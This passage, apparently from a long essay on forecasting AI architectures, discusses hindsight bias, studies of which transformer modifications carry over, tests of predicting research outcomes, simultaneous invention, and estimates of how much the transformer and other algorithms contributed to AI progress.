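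### Provisional scores

| Point | Neuralese, *AI 2027* | Daily learning, *AI 2027* | Text diffusion, Dubach | Compounding errors, LeCun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | Text carries too little information per step: open | None stated: 0 | One token at a time is slow and costly: open | Errors accumulate, but models can correct many: ½ |
| Direction | More reasoning inside the model, so far only through loops: ½ | Training never stops: open | Parallel output: open | Developers abandon autoregressive models: open |
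| Design | Vectors passed from token to token: open | Daily updates to the parameters: open | Diffusion: open | None in the argument: 0 |
| Date | March or April 2027: open | January 2027: open | None: 0 | None in the argument: 0 |
| Effect on capability | Longer reasoning without text: open | Faster AI research: open | Cheaper output, no new ability: 0 | Long answers become unreliable: 0 |
| Total so far | ½, at most 4½ | 0, at most 4 | 0, at most 3 | ½, at most 1½ |

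The half point for neuralese depends on the reports about Astra being correct. Patel can earn at most 4 points for continual learning because he named no mechanism. The design in the first column was already public when Kokotajlo and his co-writers made their forecast, so if they are right, they would mainly earn credit for judging when it would become worth using.

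## Hindsight, discarded ideas and how well researchers pick winners

The earlier cases are more vulnerable to hindsight bias than the forecasts about neuralese and daily learning, which were on record before anyone knew the result. People look for early forecasts of the transformer, the mixture of experts and the reasoning model because these designs succeeded, and a search through old papers will nearly always find someone who came close. A list of these forecasts leaves out people who reasoned the same way but backed a design that failed. Whoever judges how foreseeable a design was also already knows that it succeeded.

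### Fischhoff's experiments

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments on such judgements. In the first, students in Israel read about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Each of four other groups read the same text with an extra sentence that presented one of the outcomes as the real one, which was false for three of the groups. These groups then estimated the same probabilities from the same description. The table gives the average estimates for the war, with 20 students in each group.

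| Outcome the students were told | British victory | Gurkha victory | Stalemate, no settlement | Stalemate, settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8% | 21.3% | 32.3% | 12.3% |
| British victory | 57.2% | 14.3% | 15.3% | 13.4% |
| Gurkha victory | 30.3% | 38.4% | 20.4% | 10.5% |
| Stalemate, no settlement | 25.7% | 17.0% | 48.0% | 9.9% |
| Stalemate, settlement | 33.0% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 27.0% |

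Fischhoff repeated the test with other students and three other events. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they thought it had happened. The difference averaged 10.8 percentage points and was larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely.

Students' beliefs about the outcome also affected which facts they thought mattered. They read that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated this fact's importance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. Similarly, an engineer looking back at 2016 can easily single out the serial bottleneck because the transformer later removed it.

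Fischhoff accepts that some of this shift may be reasonable, because an outcome can teach people something about the situation. But the students could not set the knowledge aside when he asked them to. The effect was still 9.2 points in the second experiment, where they had to answer as if they did not know the ending, and 8.7 points in the third, where they had to guess how students without the ending had answered. Anyone who asks today whether an engineer could have foreseen the transformer faces the same task as the students in the third experiment.

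The size of the effect is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a replication database, lists three attempts to repeat the work, two of which failed. The successful attempt repeated the second experiment with 890 participants.

People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various events were. Weeks or months later, the same people remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. A written record avoids this problem. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) records 213 forecasts about its own experiments, nearly all with odds and most written before the experiment was run. Of these, 110 came true, 75 did not, and 28 could not be scored. The forecasters had designed the experiments themselves, and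 59% of their scored forecasts came true. Some of the 213 were very safe, such as one that an unchanged model would reproduce its earlier answers.

### Thirty designs for one bottleneck

A bottleneck usually prompts many proposals. Suppose 30 teams each publish a design to relieve the same memory limit, the hardware arguments for all 30 are equally good, and developers later adopt one. A forecaster who understands the limit perfectly has only a 1 in 30 chance of naming that design. If experiments rule out 20 of the others, the chance rises to 1 in 10.

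On the five-point score, this forecaster would get one point for the bottleneck and another for the direction if all 30 designs store less data. A forecaster can therefore score 2 without being able to choose between designs.

Now suppose that 30 forecasters each pick a design at random. The chance that at least one of them names the winner is

1 − (29 ÷ 30)³⁰ = 64%

Later writers will probably quote that forecaster and forget the other 29. If they also leave out the 29 losing designs, the argument for the winner will read like a derivation. Erdil reportedly said that DeepSeek's improvements were obvious in retrospect, but that would have sounded just as convincing about any of the 30 designs.

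A correct forecast is stronger evidence of skill when the forecaster was chosen in advance than when someone searched many forecasters for a success. Suppose a skilled forecaster names the right design 30% of the time and a guesser does so one time in 30. If an investigator picks one forecaster in advance, a correct forecast is nine times as likely from a skilled forecaster as from a guesser. If the investigator instead searches 30 forecasters for a success, a group of guessers will supply at least one 64% of the time and a skilled group almost always, so finding a success is only about 1.6 times as likely with the skilled group.

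Some real designs are more promising than others, so a well-informed forecaster should do better than 1 in 30. How much better depends on how often promising designs work and how well people can tell in advance which ones will.

### How many changes to the transformer carry over

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues rebuilt dozens of published changes to the transformer in a single code library at Google. They compared each one with a standard model of 223 million parameters, keeping the training settings the same and, in most cases, roughly matching the number of parameters or amount of arithmetic. Most of the changes did not meaningfully improve performance, although the papers that introduced them had generally reported gains.

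Of the 51 variants in their results, 15 ended pre-training with a lower error than the standard model, though several were only slightly lower. Five of the 15 are versions of one idea, the gated linear unit, in which one transformed copy of the input controls how much of another copy passes through. The successful changes tended to be small, to add parameters or computation, or to come from people who had worked in the same code library. Coding errors probably don't explain why the other designs failed to beat the standard model. The researchers asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied confirmed it was correct.

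The changes that passed included the mixture of experts, SwiGLU (a gated linear unit) and RMS normalisation, a simpler way to keep the numbers inside a model on a common scale. All three later became common in large language models, so a careful comparison in 2021 was a fairly good guide to adoption. Reasoning from hardware would not have been enough to pick SwiGLU, which predicted text better than the standard model but trained at almost the same speed and relieved no obvious limit.

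Researchers have since returned to one of the failed ideas, the looped transformer. The Universal Transformer of 2018 was an early example, and Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations to make it competitive. Only two did better than their first attempt, by cutting the number of passes from 16 to 2 and making the model slightly larger, and neither matched the standard transformer. Several looped models from 2026 also use two passes.

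Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 mostly newer changes on models with 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the unchanged model three times from different random starting points to measure how much its score varied by chance. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found that five changes were reliably worse and only two were reliably better. One of those two failed all three times they tried to train it at 3 billion parameters. The other, Softpick, which sets below-average attention weights to zero, raised average accuracy on 12 tests by 0.9 percentage points.

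The researchers chose the 19 changes by hand and did not adjust the training settings for each. A developer would normally do so, so the low success rate applies to changes added to an existing training setup without further tuning. AttnRes, a design from the makers of the Kimi models, lost 6 points in this test, but its inventors may have trained it under conditions that suited it better.

Measurements that need little compute also missed some failures. A version of attention based on the sigmoid function had a prediction error only 2.4% above the standard model's, but its accuracy on the 12 tests was 16 points lower. Small-scale benchmarks similarly did not reveal the weakness of MiniMax's first hybrids.

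### Rankings that change with size

Even a fair comparison at one size may not hold at another. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained more than 100 models of ten architectures, the largest with about 30 billion parameters. The table gives scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. The Evolved Transformer came from an automated search of possible designs, the Switch Transformer is Google's mixture-of-experts model, and the Performer uses linear attention. Models in the same row do not exactly match in size or computation.

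| Size | Transformer | Evolved Transformer | Switch Transformer | Performer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 56.9 | 57.1 | 63.8 | 48.8 |
| Small | 65.3 | 66.2 | 68.0 | 51.1 |
| Base | 74.0 | 70.5 | 74.1 | 53.4 |
| Large | 78.3 | 77.1 | 75.8 | 52.4 |
| Extra large | 81.5 | 78.3 | 75.2 | – |

Tay and colleagues found that the ordinary transformer improved fastest as computation increased, even though other designs beat it at particular sizes. A researcher with a small budget would have preferred the Evolved Transformer, but the ordinary one was better from the base size upwards.

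But extending these trends would have been misleading too. The Switch Transformer loses its lead as size increases, which looks like a reason to abandon mixtures of experts about 18 months before they began to spread. The researchers warned readers not to trust the result for their largest Switch model because they had scaled it up poorly. The Performer's error barely improved from base to large, so rejecting the Performer was fair. But by 2026, several leading open models were using other forms of linear attention alongside full or sparse attention. Testing one version at a few sizes can easily lead researchers to reject a family of designs that later succeeds in another form.

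### Tests of whether experts can tell which idea will work

Experienced researchers might still have a sense of what will work that goes beyond published trials. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, removed the results from the descriptions, and asked which method had won on more of the paper's benchmarks. The test set contained 1,585 pairs, each with at least one idea that appeared after June 2024, when the training data for their model, GPT-4.1, ended.

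For the human comparison, 25 researchers in language processing judged 45 pairs on subjects they knew, including efficient models and long texts. Five people judged each pair and spent about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right for 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%, which is about as good as chance. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and able to search older papers was right for 29, or 64.4%. The best expert on each topic reached 60%, but these experts were identified from their scores on the same pairs, so this figure also relies on hindsight.

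On the full test set, the trained system was right 77% of the time. GPT-4.1 without this training scored 51.9%, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than guessing. That description is slightly unfair, because they asked each question twice, swapping the order of the two ideas the second time, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that guessed afresh each time would have scored only 25%.

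The system was also right for 21 of 33 pairs that involved unpublished ideas. Random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time, so this is weak evidence. The whole test may also overstate the predictors' accuracy, because researchers seldom publish a method that loses to its rivals, so the worst ideas are never tested.

Choosing between two ideas is much easier than choosing among 30. In a knockout tournament where a judge compares designs two at a time, 30 designs take five rounds, so the chance that the best design survives is roughly the judge's accuracy raised to the fifth power.

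| Judge | Accuracy on one pair | Chance that the best of 30 survives |
|---|---|---|
| Expert majority, 45 pairs | 48.9% | 3% |
| Best expert on each topic, 45 pairs | 60.0% | 8% |
| Trained system, 45 pairs | 64.4% | 11% |
| Trained system, all pairs | 77.0% | 27% |

The calculation assumes that every comparison is equally hard and that mistakes are independent. The last rounds would probably be harder, because the remaining designs are closer in quality. Even so, a judge with 77% accuracy would do far better than a guesser but usually miss the winner.

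Later studies show the same mixture of skill and error. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on most of them. It picked the better idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. But their main test covers the same years as the training data, so the model could have learned from later papers which kinds of method win.

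*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five recent models could predict how much each of 269 changes, taken from eight small data-science competitions, would raise or lower a score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the changes, but its predictions accounted for only about half of the variation in outcomes. All five models also underestimated large effects. When a change had twice the typical effect, Opus predicted about 1.2 times the typical effect. This would be a serious fault in forecasting architectures, where the rare large improvement matters most.

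These studies supply the candidate ideas, but someone forecasting an architecture may have to think of them first. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models reached about 18% of the human level at matching the published ideas. *IdeaTaste* concludes that models are better at finding a field's direction than the concrete approach it takes. *Predictive Credit* (2026) mentions another test, CUSP, which separates these skills much as the five-point score does. CUSP covers the feasibility, mechanism, solution and timing of scientific advances.

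People and models do much better when they can run experiments. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), 24 human experts and 20 models worked on eight AI research problems, seeing the result of each experiment before choosing the next one. Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing time, though the interval is wide (1.15 to 4.37 times as efficient). Outside forecasters can seldom run experiments before making a prediction.

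### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a more general reason for doubt in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the course of history depends partly on what people come to know, and that nobody can work out a future discovery in advance, because that would mean already having made it. He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history by scientific methods. In a common illustration, someone in the Stone Age who predicts the invention of the wheel has to explain what a wheel is, and has then already invented it.

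The argument applies most directly to predicting a specific design. Anyone who could have described the transformer completely in 2015 could have published it then. The argument also weakens forecasts about existing designs, because an unknown rival may relieve the bottleneck first. In 2020 an engineer could have compared every known replacement for full attention and still have been wrong about the next few years, because FlashAttention did not exist yet.

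Popper's argument has less force against the other parts of a forecast. An engineer can calculate the size of a KV cache without knowing how anyone will shrink it. A forecaster can also describe a future system in part without knowing how to train one. Kokotajlo did this when he wrote that models would run longer before they answered. And many architecture forecasts, such as Dean's about the mixture of experts, concern published designs, so the forecaster does not have to invent anything. Popper's argument is about what a forecaster can derive scientifically, and it does not rule out assigning probabilities. Someone who gives each of five known designs a 15% chance, and keeps 25% for something unknown, does not claim to know the discovery in advance.

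### Inventions with several inventors

The history of simultaneous invention is more encouraging for forecasters. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. The sociologist Robert Merton found 261 examples in 1961, according to the blog (Roughly) Daily. Kelly (2010) quotes Ogburn and Thomas suggesting that the electric railway, which at least six men claimed to have invented, was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed.

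Grouped-query attention, which had two independent origins in 2023, fits this pattern. If one had failed, the other would have supplied the design.

But an invention can be inevitable without being predictable. According to AcaWiki's summary of the 1922 paper *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, inventions are inevitable once the preconditions exist, but nobody can know them in advance. Inventions described as made "at about the same time" can also be many years apart. Ogburn and Thomas's list of steamboat inventors includes Jouffroy, who ran one in 1783, and Fulton, whose famous boat dates from 1807. A company ordering chips could not use a forecast that was off by 24 years.

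Lists of simultaneous inventions also omit combinations that nobody tried for a long time, such as training recurrent networks with a parallel scan, which came 28 years after the scan itself.

Chance can also lead several teams to invent the same design. If 30 teams each chose one of the 30 possible designs at random to develop, on average about 19 designs would have at least one inventor, and about eight of those would have two or more. A historian would find that some 40% of the published designs were simultaneous inventions, although none of them was inevitable. The other designs, about 11, would have no inventor and would not appear in the history.

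When several teams are working on one problem, it is therefore easier to predict that a solution will come soon than what it will be. An observer who saw the three parallel designs of late 2016 could reasonably have expected a design like them to displace the standard recurrent network soon, but could not have predicted the transformer.

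## What an architecture forecast says about the pace of AI progress

A company ordering chips could directly use a correct forecast of the next architecture. Predicting how capable AI will be in three years would also require knowing how much the new design improves a model, compared with more compute, better data and different training. Researchers have studied this most closely for the transformer. One team credits it with about 20% of the progress in language-model algorithms over roughly a decade, and another with 72%.

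### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers usually measure a better method by the compute it saves. If an old method needs 10²⁰ FLOPs of training to reach a certain error and a new one needs 10¹⁹, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 10. Gains multiply, so researchers use logarithms to work out each one's share of the total, and a tenfold gain counts as half of a hundredfold one.

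Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the yearly gain from 231 models dating from 2012 to 2023, all with test results on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They started from the Chinchilla scaling law and assumed that parameters and training tokens became more productive at a steady rate:

error = (A ÷ N^α) × e^(−a × years) + (B ÷ D^β) × e^(−b × years)

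Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. If a and b were zero, algorithms would not have improved. The fit implies that the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold reduction each year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. From 2014 to 2023, the estimated total reduction was about 22,000-fold, while the compute that developers used grew about a million-fold.

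They then accounted for transformers separately in the formula and found a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. That equals about two years of progress at the average rate. The transformer accounts for 20% of the algorithmic gains, but only 8% of the combined growth from algorithms and compute. By this estimate, a forecaster in 2014 who predicted only the transformer would have missed most of the progress that followed.

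Ho and colleagues warned that the figure could be too low, because the transformer may also have made it worthwhile to spend more on compute. Their formula gives the transformer the same advantage at every size, so it can't account for this effect.

### A gain that grows with compute

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether the advantage depends on size. (Neil Thompson co-wrote both papers, so the two teams overlap.) They trained LSTMs and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters on web text. One set of transformers had modern components, and another left out the main improvements since 2017. For each type of model they fitted

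error − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where C is the training compute in FLOPs and 1.9 is their estimate of the error that no model can remove.

| Model | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Transformer, 2017 style | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Transformer, modern | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The larger α is, the faster the error falls as compute increases. Setting the errors of the LSTM and the 2017-style transformer equal gives the transformer's gain:

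gain = (39.7 ÷ 74.9)^(1 ÷ 0.067) × C^(0.089 ÷ 0.067 − 1) ≈ 0.000077 × C^0.328

Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore roughly doubles its advantage.

| Transformer's training compute, in FLOPs | Compute an LSTM would need for the same error |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 14 times as much |
| 10¹⁷ | 29 times |
| 10²⁰ | 280 times |
| 1.3 × 10²², a typical budget for a notable model in 2023 | 1,400 times |

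The modern components barely changed α, so they help about as much in a large model as in a small one. Their gains also overlap. Multiplying the separate gains of all the changes tested, including the transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold saving in small models, but the actual combined saving was only 7.9-fold. A forecaster who multiplies the published gains of several architecture changes will overestimate the total saving.

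Gundlach and colleagues calculate a total gain of 3,360-fold for 2023 budgets. The change from LSTMs to transformers contributes a factor of 352, or 72% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The Chinchilla law, which corrected an earlier rule that made models too large for the amount of text they learned from, contributes a factor of 3.7. Everything else contributes a factor of 2.6.

The transformer's share is much higher than 20% because the two methods assign the same improvement differently. If developers had adopted the transformer in 2017 and then only increased compute, their models would still have become more efficient every year relative to an LSTM. A formula that gives the transformer a fixed advantage would attribute the rest of that gain to new algorithms, though nobody had invented any. Gundlach and colleagues show how much the baseline matters, using a series of mixture-of-experts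 transformers trained with increasing compute. Efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs. It doesn't rise relative to dense transformers, because the researchers assume that the mixture of experts gives a constant twofold gain.

Naming an architecture is therefore more valuable than the first estimate suggests, but only to a forecaster who also knows α and the future supply of compute. Parallel chips explain why developers could train transformers quickly, but they gave forecasters no reason to expect an α of 0.089 instead of 0.067.

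The size of the gain is very uncertain. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25%, while keeping the curves consistent with the experiments at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, moves the total from 3,360 to anywhere between 485 and 35,860. The experiments end at roughly 10¹⁷ FLOPs, so the 2023 figure requires extrapolating to about 100,000 times more compute. The training texts were only 128 tokens long, which hides any advantage transformers have on long texts, but the LSTM's training signal reached back only 32 tokens, which may have hurt its performance.

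The constant gain of 2 for mixture of experts is also doubtful. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two scaling laws in which this gain, too, grows with compute. One gives a gain of 7 at 10²² FLOPs. The other, by Krajewski and colleagues, has the weaknesses described earlier.

### Estimates for recent models

Several estimates from late 2025 cover newer models and suggest faster progress. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly developers reduced the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) bases its estimate on a combined score from many benchmarks. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, early 2026) compares these estimates with other work, including a study by Whitfill, Snodin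 and Becker.

| Estimate | Yearly saving in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024, interval from updated data | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| The same study, direct observation | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| The same study, simple regression | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
| MIRI, 2025 | 16- to 60-fold | – |

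Most of the newer studies include some gains from post-training, such as reinforcement learning. They may also count reductions in compute from training a small model on a larger one's answers, which takes little compute only if the larger model's training is left out. Ho guesses that the compute needed falls 10-fold per year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He accepts that his 2024 method could be badly wrong, because it assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time. Whitfill argued that correcting this might make the growth rate as much as nine times slower.

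Better data may explain much of the progress these studies attribute to algorithms, as Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by combining model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. They trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Newer data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold.

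Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, but their measurement of both together suggests otherwise. Independent gains would multiply to 44-fold. The measured improvement was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, hardly more than from data alone. Noise in the tests may explain part of the difference. They also caution that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which can learn from more text of lower quality.

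### Byrnes's objection and the replies

Steven Byrnes doubts that algorithms have improved exponentially at all. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he accepts that the transformer and the Chinchilla law were large advances, but estimates that all other improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than 10-fold, or about 30% a year. He attributes the 8-month halving time mostly to the fixed-advantage problem described above. He says he is not an expert and has never trained a language model.

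Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat cost $73, a 600-fold reduction in seven years. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better algorithms 5, more efficient code 2.5 and better data 8, which multiply to 600. These factors are guesses he chose to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible.

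One reader objected that Gundlach's team had tested only six innovations, while DeepSeek and other developers had introduced dozens more. The reader cited Muon, a newer method for adjusting parameters during training, which alone may save half the compute. A team member replied that both their paper and the 2024 estimate cover developments only up to 2023, before most of these innovations. Byrnes raised his estimate from 3–5-fold to 10-fold after such comments.

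Another reply was that the 2024 dataset contains models of different sizes from the same years, so in principle the fit could separate better algorithms from more compute. In practice the two rose together, which makes their effects hard to distinguish. Ho has since given considerable weight to the idea that gains depend on scale, though he does not consider it proven. He points out that scale-dependent gains can't explain why models improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data is a more likely cause.

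### Extrapolating from the capability index

A forecaster can avoid the problem of causes by extending a trend in capability itself. Individual benchmarks are poorly suited to this, because models soon score close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues therefore put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, which Epoch AI also uses, with different units, for its Capabilities Index. They assume that

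score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is the sigmoid function. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. If it is one unit more capable and the slope is 2, it scores 88%. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, the fit can compare two models that share none.

The most capable models improved by 0.55 units a year, with an interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Extending this trend from late 2025 gives a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. The researchers equate this with tasks that take a person about 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The forecast includes no specific architecture, bottleneck or training method.

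Extrapolation is less reliable when the trend changes, and the result depends heavily on which models the forecaster starts from. The paper gives a capability of 1.60 for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 1.77 for GPT-4o, from May 2024. Extending the line through these two models would have predicted about 1.95 by August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. At that rate, a model would not have reached GPT-5's actual score until 2030. Applying the full trend of 0.55 a year from GPT-4 onwards would have overshot, predicting 2.93 for August 2025. That trend also includes GPT-5 and other later models, so a forecaster in 2024 could not have calculated it.

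Reasoning models account for part of the acceleration. OpenAI's o1 scores 2.28, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5, a later and much larger model without reasoning training. Epoch AI reports an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from 10 times more training compute. But reasoning can't explain all of the acceleration, because GPT-4.5 scored 0.32 units higher than GPT-4o after nine months, which is also much faster than the earlier rate. An architecture forecast would not have corrected the extrapolation, because reasoning models still used the transformer architecture.

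### What constraints add to a trend

Constraints can give a forecaster a reason to depart from a fitted trend. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, by the formula above, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by about 59% a year. If compute only doubled each year, because of a power shortage, for example, the advantage would grow by 26% a year. If compute stayed constant, the advantage would not grow. A forecaster who lowers the growth rate of compute but leaves algorithmic progress at its old rate will therefore probably overestimate AI progress.

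Some improvements also have a calculable limit. In the large training runs since 2022 that one of Byrnes's readers listed, the chips achieved 38% to 55% of their maximum arithmetic speed, so even perfect code would make those runs only 1.8 to 2.6 times as fast. Developers have worked hard just to maintain that percentage as they connect more chips.

Engineering constraints are more useful for predicting prices and context length than benchmark scores. Grouped-query attention and FlashAttention save memory and time, so neither appears as a gain when researchers count only training FLOPs. Yet engineers can anticipate changes like these from hardware better than they can other kinds. Someone who had predicted MiniMax's sparse attention could have inferred a lot about the cost of processing long documents, but almost nothing about the next score on the capability index.

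The indirect effects may be larger. Patel and Han argue that work on models since 2019 was valuable mainly because it made more compute usable, by preventing training failures and shortages of memory and bandwidth. On this view, a design such as mixture of experts helps a trend continue. A forecaster who extends the trend has already assumed that developers will find such designs, so adding a bonus for each one would count the benefit twice.

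Hardware schedules can also help predict when a change will arrive. Storing numbers in fewer bits saves money only when chips can calculate efficiently in the smaller format, so developers have little reason to adopt a format before those chips arrive. Chips take a long time to develop, which gives outsiders some warning. Byrnes notes a risk of double counting here too. If a new chip and new software together cut the cost of training by a factor of 1.3, an analyst might record the saving once as better hardware and again as a better algorithm.

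### AI systems that search for architectures

People carried out the research behind all these trends. AI systems that run experiments on architectures could speed up this research, but there is little evidence of this from 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 did well in the TasteVal experiments described earlier, but solving predefined problems efficiently does not show that a system can invent a successor to the transformer.

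Compute may limit such systems as well, since the ranking of designs can change with model size. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, written by a University of Chicago team and published by Epoch AI, found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Using an earlier version of the Gundlach results, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months from 2017 to 2025 as compute grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months if every model had used 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Nearly all of the growth in the fixed-compute case came from the transformer.

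Forethought also gives a reason to expect the opposite. More compute makes good designs easier to notice, because their advantage over existing ones grows. If nobody had invented the transformer until 2026, even a badly built one might have beaten an LSTM by a factor of 100. Future compute could similarly reveal designs that look useless today, and past rates of discovery are weak evidence of how many such designs exist.

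Data may be easier for AI systems to improve than architecture. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, observes that an automated researcher could simply train models on different selections of text and compare the results. If data has driven most recent progress, AI research could accelerate without a change in architecture. Ho now thinks a runaway acceleration from software alone is less likely than he once believed, mainly because of the need for compute. He still gives roughly a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold improvement in a single year once AI systems do the research.
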